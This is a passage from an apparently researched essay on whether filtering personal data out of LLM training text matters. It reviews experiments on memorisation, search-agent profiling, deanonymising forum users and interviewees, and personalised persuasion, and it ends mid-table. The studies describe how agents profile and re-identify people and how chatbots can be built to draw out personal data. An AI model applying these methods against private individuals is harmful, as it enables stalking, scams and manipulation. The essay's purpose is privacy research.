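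It is hard to tell how much the hint helped, because it appeared in only 5 of the 105 queries and the other answers could have outweighed it. But when Staufer and Morehouse tested the method on well-known people with Llama 3.1 8B, it found 53.50% of facts with the 20 random pairs and 52.98% without them, which suggests that the random pairs did little to offset the hint. Luo and colleagues found that apparent recall of contact details nearly vanished once the prompt contained no clues to the answer. Nobody has repeated the EU study under that condition. An attacker who does not know the answer cannot supply its first two letters, so his results would probably be worse.

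The second argument is that participants rated 60.8% of GPT-4o's answers correct when they had seen the fact online or put it there themselves, compared with 32.2% for other facts. One would expect this difference if GPT-4o had learned the facts from the web.

But the two groups contain different kinds of fact. People said their gender was online in 87% of cases, and the model can usually infer gender from a first name. They said their height was online in only 19% of cases, and the model never got a height right. If the model did equally well on each kind of fact whether or not it was online, the different mix of facts in the two groups would still produce accuracy of about 54% for online facts and 38% for the rest. That difference is roughly half of the actual gap.

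The other half may reflect real knowledge about some participants. It could also have arisen because people saw the tool's output before they said whether the fact was available online, and a correct answer may have convinced some of them that it must be.

In a follow-up paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) state that memorisation, inference and reliance on base rates cannot be told apart from the output alone. They maintain that the distinction matters less to the person concerned, because the model attaches a claim to their name either way. That is a fair point about privacy, but the distinction matters a good deal to an attacker, who gains nothing from a guess that anyone could make from a name. It also matters for filtering, because deleting every page about Ruth Abbott would not stop a model from inferring that she is a woman who speaks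 English.

### What people feared and what they tested

In a separate survey, Staufer and Morehouse asked 155 EU residents how concerned they would be if a model generated various details about them, whether correct or made up. On a scale from 1 to 4, average concern was highest for phone number (3.62), followed by residence (3.52) and medical condition (3.40). Half said they would not be concerned at all about physical characteristics such as eye colour.

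The people who used the tool mostly avoided the facts that worried the survey group. Fewer than 3% tested their phone number, and fewer than 3% tested a medical condition. GPT-4o got none of these right, but with so few tests, the evidence is weakest for the facts that cause the most concern. Staufer and colleagues suggest that participants choose harmless traits when a tool offers them alongside sensitive ones.

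Participants said that only 4% of the answers they saw violated their privacy. But after the researchers explained the EU's right to be forgotten, 72% said they would want models to erase or correct personal data about them. Some said this was because the data was theirs, and others because they expected it to be full of errors. The 72% figure shows that participants wanted control over their data, and it would not necessarily fall if models knew very little about them.

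### Newer models and more context

The audit gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only a person's name. An attacker often also knows the person's town or job, which could help a model pick out the right person among those who share the name. Staufer and Morehouse expect such details to make models produce more. In the earlier WikiMem tests, though, adding up to four true facts about a person consistently lowered the scores.

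Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested 36 newer models without web search, giving each one a person's name, role, affiliation and field. A separate model graded the answers and gave credit only for specific, true facts that nobody could have guessed from the question, so a correct nationality or a plausible career earned no credit. This scoring accounts for base rates far better than the EU study does.

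On average, 40% of the models recognised each working researcher, 12% recognised each gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 9% recognised each person listed as an author on the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's published report on that model. For invented people, the share was at most 2%. Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people through named works, such as a well-known paper or a piece of software, and that appearing on a long list of contributors makes almost no difference.

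All of these people have left more traces on the web than Abbott, whose single staff page resembles an entry on such a list. Her score would probably be close to that of the invented people. The averages combine models with different scores, and an attacker can pick the one that does best. But one correct fact was enough to count as recognition, even if it was of little use to a stalker, such as the title of the person's paper.

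A newer model can also attribute a famous person's details to a private individual with the same name. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested three current commercial models, which recognised between 93% and 99% of 995 celebrities. They gave the models short texts about ordinary people and asked for facts that the texts did not contain. When the person in the text had a celebrity's name, one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, supplied the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often than when the name was invented. Reminding the model that the person might only share the celebrity's name removed the effect. If Ruth Abbott, a bookkeeper, had the same name as a famous actor, a scammer who relied on such a model might write to her as if she were an actor.

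## Experiments that compare models with and without web search

Without search, models produce little information about people like Ruth Abbott that a stranger could not guess, but a fraudster or stalker has no reason to leave search off. The results of the two main experiments that compare models with and without search seem to conflict. In one, models got almost no facts right until they could search. In the other, three models identified the speaker in 15% to 28% of anonymous interviews without searching.

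### Profiles from a name and an affiliation

Chen and colleagues picked 30 people at random from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent. Each system received only a person's name and main affiliation, and reviewers manually checked every fact it stated. The table gives the share of stated facts that were correct, followed by the average number of facts stated per person. "Reasoning" means a mode where the model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

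| Model | No search | Search | Search and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% of 3.7 | 70.6% of 7.6 | 92.4% of 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% of 3.3 | not reported | 3.8% of 16.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0% of 8.0 | 8.2% of 6.1 | 9.6% of 7.3 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 0% of 3.9 | 6.4% of 4.2 | 2.3% of 2.9 |
| DeepSeek (V3, or R1 for reasoning) | 0% of 2.9 | 2.8% of 6.0 | 5.1% of 10.5 |

GPT-4o gave no correct facts per person without search, about five with search, and eight or nine with search and reasoning. Some of the other models refused most requests when they could not search, so they may have known facts they did not give. But without search, GPT-4o answered for nine people in ten and DeepSeek V3 answered for everyone, and neither got any facts right.

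Without search, Li and Shi's models recognised working researchers far more often, but these models were newer and received more detailed prompts. Also, many first authors at a conference are doctoral students, who have had little time to produce the well-known work that models recognise.

The two conditions differed in more than search. Chen and colleagues ran the models without search through the developers' programming interfaces, but with search through the developers' websites, which may add instructions or use a different version of the model. This could shift the percentages somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from 0% to 92%.

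Search helped the other models very little. With search and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced nearly 17 claims per person, and more than 96% of them were wrong. Meta AI's research mode produced 18 per person, and under 1% were right. A scammer who trusted either model would write emails with many of the kind of mistakes that made people suspicious in Francia and colleagues' phishing test.

Gemini did better when Chen and colleagues used it to run their own agent, IcebergExplorer. The agent searches in several rounds, uses what it has found to decide what to look for next, and discards pages that seem to be about somebody else. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, 93% of them right, in 21 minutes and for under three dollars. The chance that retrieval supplies a usable fact, *r*, can therefore depend more on the search system around a model than on the model.

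Three doctoral students who did the same job by hand averaged 15 facts per person in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. The agent's count of 96 may be higher partly because people have little reason to list every award and web link as a separate fact. Even so, the agent is cheap enough for an attacker to profile hundreds of people, which would take the students weeks.

The agent mostly found information about accomplishments and links to online profiles, which are of limited use to a stalker. It found contact details and locations less often, but 86% to 87% of those it gave were correct, on average across four versions of the agent. It found almost nothing about health or money.

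Chen and colleagues chose academics because they are unusually easy to look up. An earlier experiment, *When LLMs Go Online* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024), has the same limitation. It had web-connected agents collect the contact details of computer science professors, and counted a detail as found if any of five attempts matched. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the agents reached 95.9% accuracy on email addresses and 71.4% on phone numbers. Without search, Luo and colleagues' largest model almost never gave the right email address when given a person's name. The two studies tested different people and models, but universities list professors' email addresses on staff pages, and filtering a model's training data would not hide them from a search.

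Chen and colleagues then tried their agent on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three-quarters of the volunteers said that some of the information had gone online without their consent.

For one volunteer, the agent followed a link from a personal homepage to a public account about hobbies. The location tags on the posts clustered around cafés near the volunteer's workplace on some days and in another city at weekends. The agent used these tags and a series of restaurant reviews to work out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of income, all of which the volunteer confirmed. No page stated any of these facts, so a search engine alone would not have returned them, and a model could not have memorised them from one page.

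The volunteers are more like Abbott than the researchers are, but people who agree to an audit may have more online than most. We also can't tell from an average of 68 facts how well the agent did on the volunteer with the least online. Chen and colleagues did not report how many facts about the volunteers a model could state without search. Czybik and colleagues' quick search found nothing usable for more than half of the university members they looked up, and for some people even a patient search may find only a name on a staff page.

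### Traits and identities worked out from posts

The commute is an example of inference, which researchers had studied before models could search. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the source of the hook-turn example, tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with comments from 2012 to early 2016. Members of the team read the comments and recorded up to eight traits per person, which the models then tried to guess. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, agreed with the human readers on 85.5% of traits at its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Agreement was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%), with location at 86.2% and occupation at 71.6%. The team estimated that the model cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took a 240th of the time.

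The people who wrote the posts never confirmed any of these traits, so the percentages measure agreement with careful readers. The team also chose forums where people were likely to reveal something personal and dropped the traits the readers were unsure about. Abbott's posts about tomatoes would give a model less personal information.

Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the comments, and found only a few common web addresses and quotations. GPT-4 did use knowledge in its weights, such as the fact that drivers make hook turns in Melbourne, but this was knowledge about the city rather than the blogger. A developer could therefore remove every page about private individuals from the training data without reducing a model's ability to make such inferences.

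An attacker who can get the target talking does not need existing posts. In a simulation, Staab and colleagues gave a friendly chatbot the hidden aim of learning its conversation partner's location, age and sex, and it guessed right 59.2% of the time. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and its partner, so the figure may not hold for real people. But real people seem poor at recognizing the danger. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only slightly better than chance.

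Traits are more dangerous when they can be used to find someone's name. Re-identification means linking text without a name to the person who wrote it or whom it describes. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 people (67%), at a cost of one to four dollars each, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It did worse on 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, naming 9 of them.

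People who link their accounts to their real names are probably less careful than most, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes their results look better. They also tested the agent on real interviews that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published with identifying details removed. Among 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly and 2 wrongly. The researchers could check these answers only by hand, because the true names are not public.

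A stalker often already knows who the target is and wants to find an account she keeps under another name. Lermen and colleagues tested this kind of search by looking for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among some 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their system used models to summarise the accounts, shortlist similar ones and compare the best candidates closely. With the confidence threshold set high enough that 99% of its matches were right, it found 45.1% of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from a 2008 attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

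Occasional posters like Abbott are much harder to identify than prolific ones. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them up again. When 90% of its matches were correct, the system linked 3.1% of users who had mentioned a single film in both sets, compared with 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

It is unclear how much memorised training data contributed to the results. Lermen and colleagues suspect that Hacker News and Reddit are in most training datasets and LinkedIn is not. They argue that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the models did better when they reasoned for longer. But longer reasoning could also help a model recall memorised data. Running their web agent with search switched off would have been a more direct test, but they did not do this.

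### Names for anonymous interviews

Wen and Li (2026) compared models with and without web search in *AGENTDOXX*. They started with r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people introduce themselves and invite questions, and selected 822 people whose posts linked to a working web page about them. A model extracted facts from each page, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote an invented interview in which the person discussed using AI at work. The interviews left out names and other direct identifiers, but about half of the extracted facts were still stated or implied. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

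Wen and Li asked models to name the person interviewed. They tested eleven configurations with search, then ran four of the same models again without it. All the models with search used the same search service and could make up to ten searches per interview, so this comparison isolates the effect of search better than Chen and colleagues' does.

The five best configurations named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people. They included Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights anyone can download. Without search, these two and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, another open-weight model, still named between 15% and 28%. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and smaller model, named 2.8%.

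These percentages are a poor guide to the risk for the general public, because journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors and actors make up 57% of the sample, and everyone in it had gone on Reddit to attract attention. Even within this group, counting only confident answers, the configurations named professors 51% of the time on average and actors 6%, perhaps because a professor's field, employer and publications point to one person, while a film credit is shared by the whole cast. When Wen and Li searched for the people behind Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, only 43 names, or 3.4%, held up over repeated runs.

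Memory mattered much more here than in Chen and colleagues' experiment, partly because of the choice of people. The models were also newer, and the task was different. Here a model only had to name the person, and an interview full of details gave it many ways to do so. Chen and colleagues gave models the name and asked for everything else, but a name alone is a weak prompt for recall, as in the *Hubble* experiments.

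The design may also have favoured memory over search. Wen and Li removed all r/IAmA pages from the search results because these would have given the answer away, but they could not remove what the models had already learned from those pages in training. If Lermen and colleagues are right that most training collections include Reddit, some models had been trained on the posts in which these people introduced themselves.

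### How a remembered name guides a search

Wen and Li also examined where the person's name first appeared in each successful search. They call it discovery when the name appeared in the search results and the model then used it in a later query. They call it corroboration when the model put the name into a query before any result had shown it, then used the results to check its guess.

Suppose an interview describes an unnamed surgeon who has also written a book about crossing a desert on foot. Identifying her is much easier for a model that has a partial memory of her, because it can search for her name and check whether the details fit. Without that memory, it has to search for surgeons and desert crossings, and the right page may not appear.

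Kimi K3 identified 22.4% of all the people through corroboration and 19.1% through discovery. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 20.9% and 20.8%. When Wen and Li reran both models without search on the corroboration cases, the models still named 81% and 80% of the people, which is strong evidence that the names had come from memory. On the discovery cases, the models named only 25% and 18%.

Search also helped the models judge which of their answers were correct. Kimi K3 gave a confident answer for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it, though over 93% of its confident answers were still correct without search. DeepSeek-V4 Flash became overconfident without search. The answers in which it expressed the most confidence were 99% correct with search and 55% correct without it, so an attacker who relied on DeepSeek-V4 Flash without search would often pursue the wrong person.

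### Whether search makes filtering pointless

The case against filtering is that the personal facts a model is most likely to memorise are also easy to find by searching, so anyone with a search tool would lose almost nothing if developers removed facts about private individuals from the model's weights.

Chen and colleagues' results support this argument for an attacker who starts with a name. Without search, GPT-4o could state no correct facts about the 30 researchers, while search supplied eight or nine facts per person. A filter would therefore have had almost nothing to remove. The man who wrote to Ruth Abbott would be in the same position, because a filter would have left her employer's website online.

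Wen and Li's results are harder to interpret, because their ablation removes search and keeps memory, whereas filtering would do the reverse. The effect of a perfect filter on the models' success would be:

**Benefit of filtering = success with memory and search − success with search alone**

The experiment measured success with memory and search together, and with memory alone. It did not measure success with search alone, which would require a model trained on no text about these people.

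The corroboration cases suggest that a filter would have cut Kimi K3's success by at most about 22 percentage points, nearly half of its total. The cut would have been that large if a search without the remembered name would have found none of the people in those cases, and zero if it would have found all of them.

Some evidence suggests that the true figure is well below 22 points. The other three configurations in the leading group, two Gemini models and GPT-5.6 Terra, did about as well as Kimi K3 with the same search tool, but relied on discovery three to five times as often as on corroboration. This suggests that search can find many of the people whom Kimi K3 remembered. The evidence is not conclusive, because models with similar scores may have identified different people. These models may also have recognised names in the search results more easily because they already had some memory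 of them.

On the other hand, memory and search can achieve more together than the formula *g* × *w* × (1 − *r*) allows, because it treats them as separate sources, each of which either supplies the fact or doesn't. In about a fifth of Kimi K3's corroboration cases, the model failed without search, even though in the run with search it had put the person's name into a query before seeing it in any result. Some of these failures may be chance differences between runs. In others, the model's memory was probably too weak to produce an answer but strong enough to suggest where to look. A filter would remove that advantage too, so the formula can understate how much filtering helps people whom a model partly remembers.

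This has the best experimental support of the ways a model's weights could still matter once it can search. But the experiments used people with public careers, and the task started with a detailed description of them. It would matter to Abbott only if she had said something anonymously and a model had stored enough about her to suggest her name. A single line on a staff page probably isn't enough.

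Deleted pages may be another exception, since filtering has its full benefit when the weights hold the last copy of a fact. Wen and Li's results cannot show how often this happens, because all 822 people in their study had a working page when it began. The deleted posts that Chen and colleagues describe and the vanished pages in the early work on GPT-2 cannot show this either, because a search might still have found copies.

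Such copies make it hard to tell whether a fact remains only in a model, and they often keep *r* above zero after deletion. But deletion can work. Chen and colleagues helped some of their volunteers request erasure, and publishers took down both the original pages and later copies. Each successful deletion makes filtering more valuable, because the model's weights may then be the last place the fact remains. Filtering and deletion therefore work better together than either does alone.

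Web search cannot find information that was never public, but a model can learn it if a company trains the model further on customer records, internal emails or users' conversations. If Abbott's employer did this with its payroll correspondence, anyone with access to the model might be able to extract private details from it. Neither search ablation covers this case, because both used public information. The evidence that this is a real danger comes from studies of memorisation during fine-tuning. Removing private individuals from the original web training text would not prevent it, because the company adds the sensitive records afterwards.

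People can run open-weight models on their own computers without an internet connection, and Wen and Li's results without search show that such models can name some people offline. An attacker working this way would avoid leaving a record with a search company. The three open-weight models also processed between a seventh and an eleventh as many tokens per interview without search as with it, so somebody with a huge collection of anonymous texts might rely on a model's memory for a first pass and use web search only on the promising cases.

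These studies give no evidence that attackers work offline. The same open-weight models can use a search tool, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash identified far more people when they did. An attacker who stayed offline would miss most of the people he could identify with search, and he could probably only guess about someone like Abbott.

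## Persuasion experiments that give a model personal data

A campaigner who wants Ruth Abbott to back a local tax rise may learn from a model or a search engine that she is a bookkeeper in her fifties. The fact helps him only if a message that uses it convinces her more than one that doesn't. Researchers test this by giving a model facts about the people it tries to persuade. Participants usually supply the facts themselves, so the experiments measure how much accurate knowledge helps a persuader, regardless of its source. They estimate *g*, the gain from personalisation, in the formula for the benefit of filtering.

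In the standard design, participants fill in a form about themselves and rate how strongly they agree with a statement. Researchers randomly assign whether the model sees the form. The model then argues for one side, in a single message or a conversation, and the participants rate the statement again. If opinions move further when the model has seen the form, the researchers can attribute the difference to the personal data, provided that everything else stayed the same. Comparing a model that has personal data with a human who has none also measures any difference in skill between models and humans. Confusion between these two comparisons has led people to misinterpret one often-quoted result.

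### The baseline behind an 81% rise

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another participant online for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

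The researchers treated positions closer to the opponent's side as higher on the scale and compared the odds that a participant would finish above a given point. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Opponent | Compared with | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | Human without | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | Human without | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
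| GPT-4 with personal data | Human without | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | GPT-4 without | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% |

The well-known 81.2% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it, so it combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the second effect. The central estimate for that comparison is about 1.49, the ratio of the other two GPT-4 results (1.812 ÷ 1.219).

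A percentage change in odds also sounds larger than the resulting change in the share of people. If half of the participants would have finished above a given point on the five-point scale after debating a human, an 81.2% rise in the odds would bring that share to 64%. In a simpler analysis, GPT-4 with personal data shifted opinions 0.36 points more on that scale than humans without the data did.

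The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without (P = 0.04). A P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the data had no effect. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error and corrected the value to 0.07 (*Author Correction*, 2026). They now write that this comparison cannot establish an extra advantage from personalisation. Personal data may still help a persuader, because most of the interval lies above zero. With 150 participants in each GPT-4 condition, the experiment was too small to distinguish a slight disadvantage from a doubling of the odds.

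Other researchers have described this result without making the baseline clear. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), a persuasion experiment with 33 people, summarises it as models being about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. A reader would naturally take this as a comparison with the same models without the demographics, but the estimate for that comparison is 48.7%.

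It is also unclear what GPT-4 did with the data. Salvi and colleagues analysed the wording of the debates and found hardly any difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal information. The information may have changed which arguments GPT-4 chose, but counts of pronouns or emotional words would not show that.

Personality offers another basis for tailoring. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, asked people in the UK to rate the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements from 1 to 5. They tested one trait, openness to experience, which is roughly a taste for the new over the familiar. A questionnaire gave each reader's score and a language model gave each advertisement's. From these they calculated:

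**Mismatch = |reader's openness − advertisement's openness|**

Both scores are in standard deviations from their averages. For real Facebook advertisements, each unit of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 to 0.08 points. For advertisements that ChatGPT rewrote to suit open or less open readers, the drop was 0.03 points. With the older GPT-3, the drop was 0.01 points and could have been due to chance.

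Simchon and colleagues argue that even small effects matter in a close election. They simulated 100,000 readers and estimated that removing a typical mismatch would lift 2,490 more of them above the midpoint of the rating scale. However, a reader can call an advertisement persuasive without changing her mind. Participants also saw no neutral version of the rewritten advertisements, so the drop could reflect the harm of a bad match as much as the benefit of a good one.

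The advantage also seems hard to remove by warning people. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political advertisements in three studies and found that the advantage remained (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### Larger experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

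People who talked with the leading models moved 8.6 to 11.8 points more than people who had no such conversation. Personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), which is at most about a twentieth of that effect.

The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations along with the participants' opinions, reasons and nine facts such as age and party. Finally, they built a scoring model that used all this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. None of these methods added more than one point.

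Other changes increased persuasion much more. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points, so personal data about the participant added about as much as one or two more claims. Many of the extra claims were wrong, since the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

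If 0.43 points is about right, a perfect filter would reduce the average shift in opinion from this kind of persuasion by less than half a point out of 100, even if the weights held every useful fact about a private individual and no search could find any of them. The result does not contradict Salvi and colleagues, whose wide interval easily includes an effect this small.

An earlier experiment found no gain from tailoring messages to the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write a message of about 200 words for each participant. Generic messages moved opinions by 6.20 points on average, and messages that used correct facts about the reader moved them by 4.83. Chance could explain the difference, so the experiment does not show that tailoring made messages less persuasive. Hackenburg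 and Margetts also warned against reading it as proof that tailoring cannot work. Replying to critics in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they repeated that they had tested one model with one way of prompting it, and that better models or methods might make tailoring more effective.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, with 1,862 Americans on immigration and 1,819 on what teachers may say about politics in class. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing view. Its messages shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 points in most conditions, and messages based on the participant's traits and beliefs did about as well as generic ones. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43.

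Meta-analyses so far provide little evidence on whether personal data makes models more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and humans. Only one of their 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from the debates that Salvi and colleagues ran. Simchon and colleagues cite a broader review of message tailoring, which found a correlation of 0.17 between tailoring and persuasion. Squaring that correlation suggests that tailoring accounts for roughly 3% of the variation in how people responded.

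### Clicks and donations

People may say that a message persuades them and then do nothing about it, so El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) tested real advertisements in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*. They bought the advertisements on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook, to promote one newspaper travel article to people in the UK. Models wrote a generic text and three texts for each of four audiences. The first of the three adapted the tone, the second added themes that the model associated with the audience, and the third picked out details of the article that might appeal to that audience. Another version had a picture and no text. The table shows the percentage of people reached who interacted with each advertisement, for example by liking or sharing it.

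| Audience | No text | Generic | Tone | Added themes | Chosen details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

No form of tailoring reliably raised engagement. The only statistically clear effect was that people over 55 responded less to the version that imitated how older people supposedly talk.

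Meta's system chose which members of each audience saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than the text they saw. The wording also affected its choices. In a separate test without any instructions about the audience, a text written in a tone meant for women cut the share of men among those reached from 63% to 54%. Two of the three texts written for older people reduced the over-55s' share from 14% to about 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. Personalising an advertisement can therefore change who sees it without making it more convincing.

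The same researchers asked 800 people which version they preferred. Men, women and young adults chose the generic text most often, although it had done no better in the live test. People over 55 thought others their age would like the version with the adapted tone, which had put that age group off.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured behaviour through donations. People in the United States read six short appeals from cancer research charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote half of the appeals, and humans the rest. Each personalised appeal addressed one of 24 groups, which the researchers defined by age, sex, left or right politics, and whether members were religious.

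In the first study, with 658 people, personalised appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, each personalised appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for each generic appeal, a difference of about a quarter of a cent in real money. GPT-4.5's appeals were the same in both studies, but for the second the researchers recruited ordinary people to write new appeals for readers like themselves. The two studies' results must therefore differ because of the readers, the new human-written appeals or chance.

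Participants in the second study gave more money in response to personalised appeals than to generic ones, but did not rate them as significantly more persuasive, whoever had written them. Ratings alone would have missed the gain. In the result on Meta, by contrast, people expressed a preference that did not show up in their behaviour. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the weakness of ratings by assuming that they always exaggerate the effect.

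### Facts that a form leaves out

Age, sex and party may be the wrong facts to give a model. Hackenburg and Margetts found that GPT-4 was no more persuasive with nine attributes than with one, and that no single attribute worked better than the others. They suggest that models may poorly represent what people in a given group think, or may reduce the group to its most common opinion. GPT-4 might write to Abbott as a typical rural woman in her fifties, even though she disagrees with most of her neighbours about hospital funding.

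Hackenburg and colleagues gave models something more personal than age, the participant's own reasons for holding an opinion. These ought to be more useful in an argument, but they did not make a large difference either. Participants still gave these reasons in answer to a researcher's question, however, and Argyle and colleagues leave open the possibility that a hard-to-obtain fact would work better than those they used.

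Chen and colleagues offer some evidence about richer profiles. Their search agent profiled 30 volunteers, and they then used GPT-4.1 to write job, product and headline suggestions for each one. Half of the suggestions drew on the profile and half did not, and the volunteers picked the most appealing without knowing which were which. Suggestions that used the profile won 87% to 90% of the votes against suggestions written with no knowledge of the person, and 70% to 80% against a model that could search and reason but lacked the agent's more thorough method.

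These are the largest effects of personal knowledge in any of the experiments, but they concern relevance. A bookkeeper will prefer a bookkeeping job to a random one without having to change her mind about anything. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the volunteers would have applied for the jobs or bought the products. The result suggests that a detailed profile could help someone write a message that its recipient will open, which matters for spear-phishing but much less for persuading someone about taxes.

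*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model is more persuasive when it receives live measurements of a person's body. In the experiment, 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state and adapt its tone. Before participants learned that the model was receiving these measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had them and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole experiment, participants' opinions moved towards the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without.

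With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The comparison changed the model's instructions as well as its data, so the instruction to adapt its tone may explain part of the difference. In a pilot, though, judges rarely noticed emotional adaptation when the model had only the instructions. If the effect holds up in larger samples, a persuader may gain more from knowing how somebody feels at that moment than from knowing their age or job. Abbott's pulse during an argument isn't on any web page, so filtering training data or limiting search would not affect this advantage.

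### What people tell the model themselves

Having personal data in advance may help a model less in a conversation, because people reveal information about themselves as they talk. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a model that started with no information about a participant still read everything the participant wrote over several turns. If participants said they opposed a policy because of its cost, the model could respond to that concern without prior data about them. The 0.43 points therefore measure what advance information adds to what a model learns during the conversation.

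This explanation cannot account for all the weak results. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from personal data even with single messages, which gave the model no chance to learn anything from the reader. Argyle and colleagues also found no gain with single messages.

Researchers also disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found that six turns of direct argument were about as persuasive as one generic message. Argyle's team used short conversations and covered only two issues, and either limitation might explain the difference. Both teams agree that a model doesn't need personal data to be persuasive.

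Chatbots can also be designed to collect personal data. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people that compared ordinary chatbots with ones designed to ask for personal details. The latter obtained significantly more personal data. The most effective ones offered sympathy and shared stories in return, and participants saw them as hardly riskier than an ordinary chatbot. All the models had open weights, and the smaller ones had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so building such a chatbot does not require the most advanced technology.

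An attacker who can get Abbott to chat may therefore learn things that aren't on any web page, such as the name of the colleague who approves payments. He has to reach her first, but once she replies, it makes little difference whether the model's weights contain anything about her.

Many chatbots also keep a record of each user for use in later conversations. This record is separate from the model's weights and belongs to one account, so a stranger who asks the same chatbot about Abbott does not receive it. However, the company that runs the service could use it to influence her, and so could anyone who took over her account. The record could reveal far more than a staff page, because research that Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues review found that people had shared medical records and payslips with ChatGPT.

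Salvi, Hackenburg, Argyle and their colleagues all used answers that participants had given for the studies, which are a poor substitute for months of private conversation. Their results therefore cannot rule out a larger effect from a service's stored memory of its users. Reducing that risk would require limits on what the service stores and how it may use the record, because filtering the training text would not affect the stored record.

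### The cost of a wrong fact

All the gains so far depend on correct information. A model that relies on its weights may confuse Abbott with somebody else or invent a detail, so the effect of wrong information matters just as much. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this by giving GPT-4 attributes that did not belong to the reader. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinions, compared with people who saw no message.

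| Issue | Generic message | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
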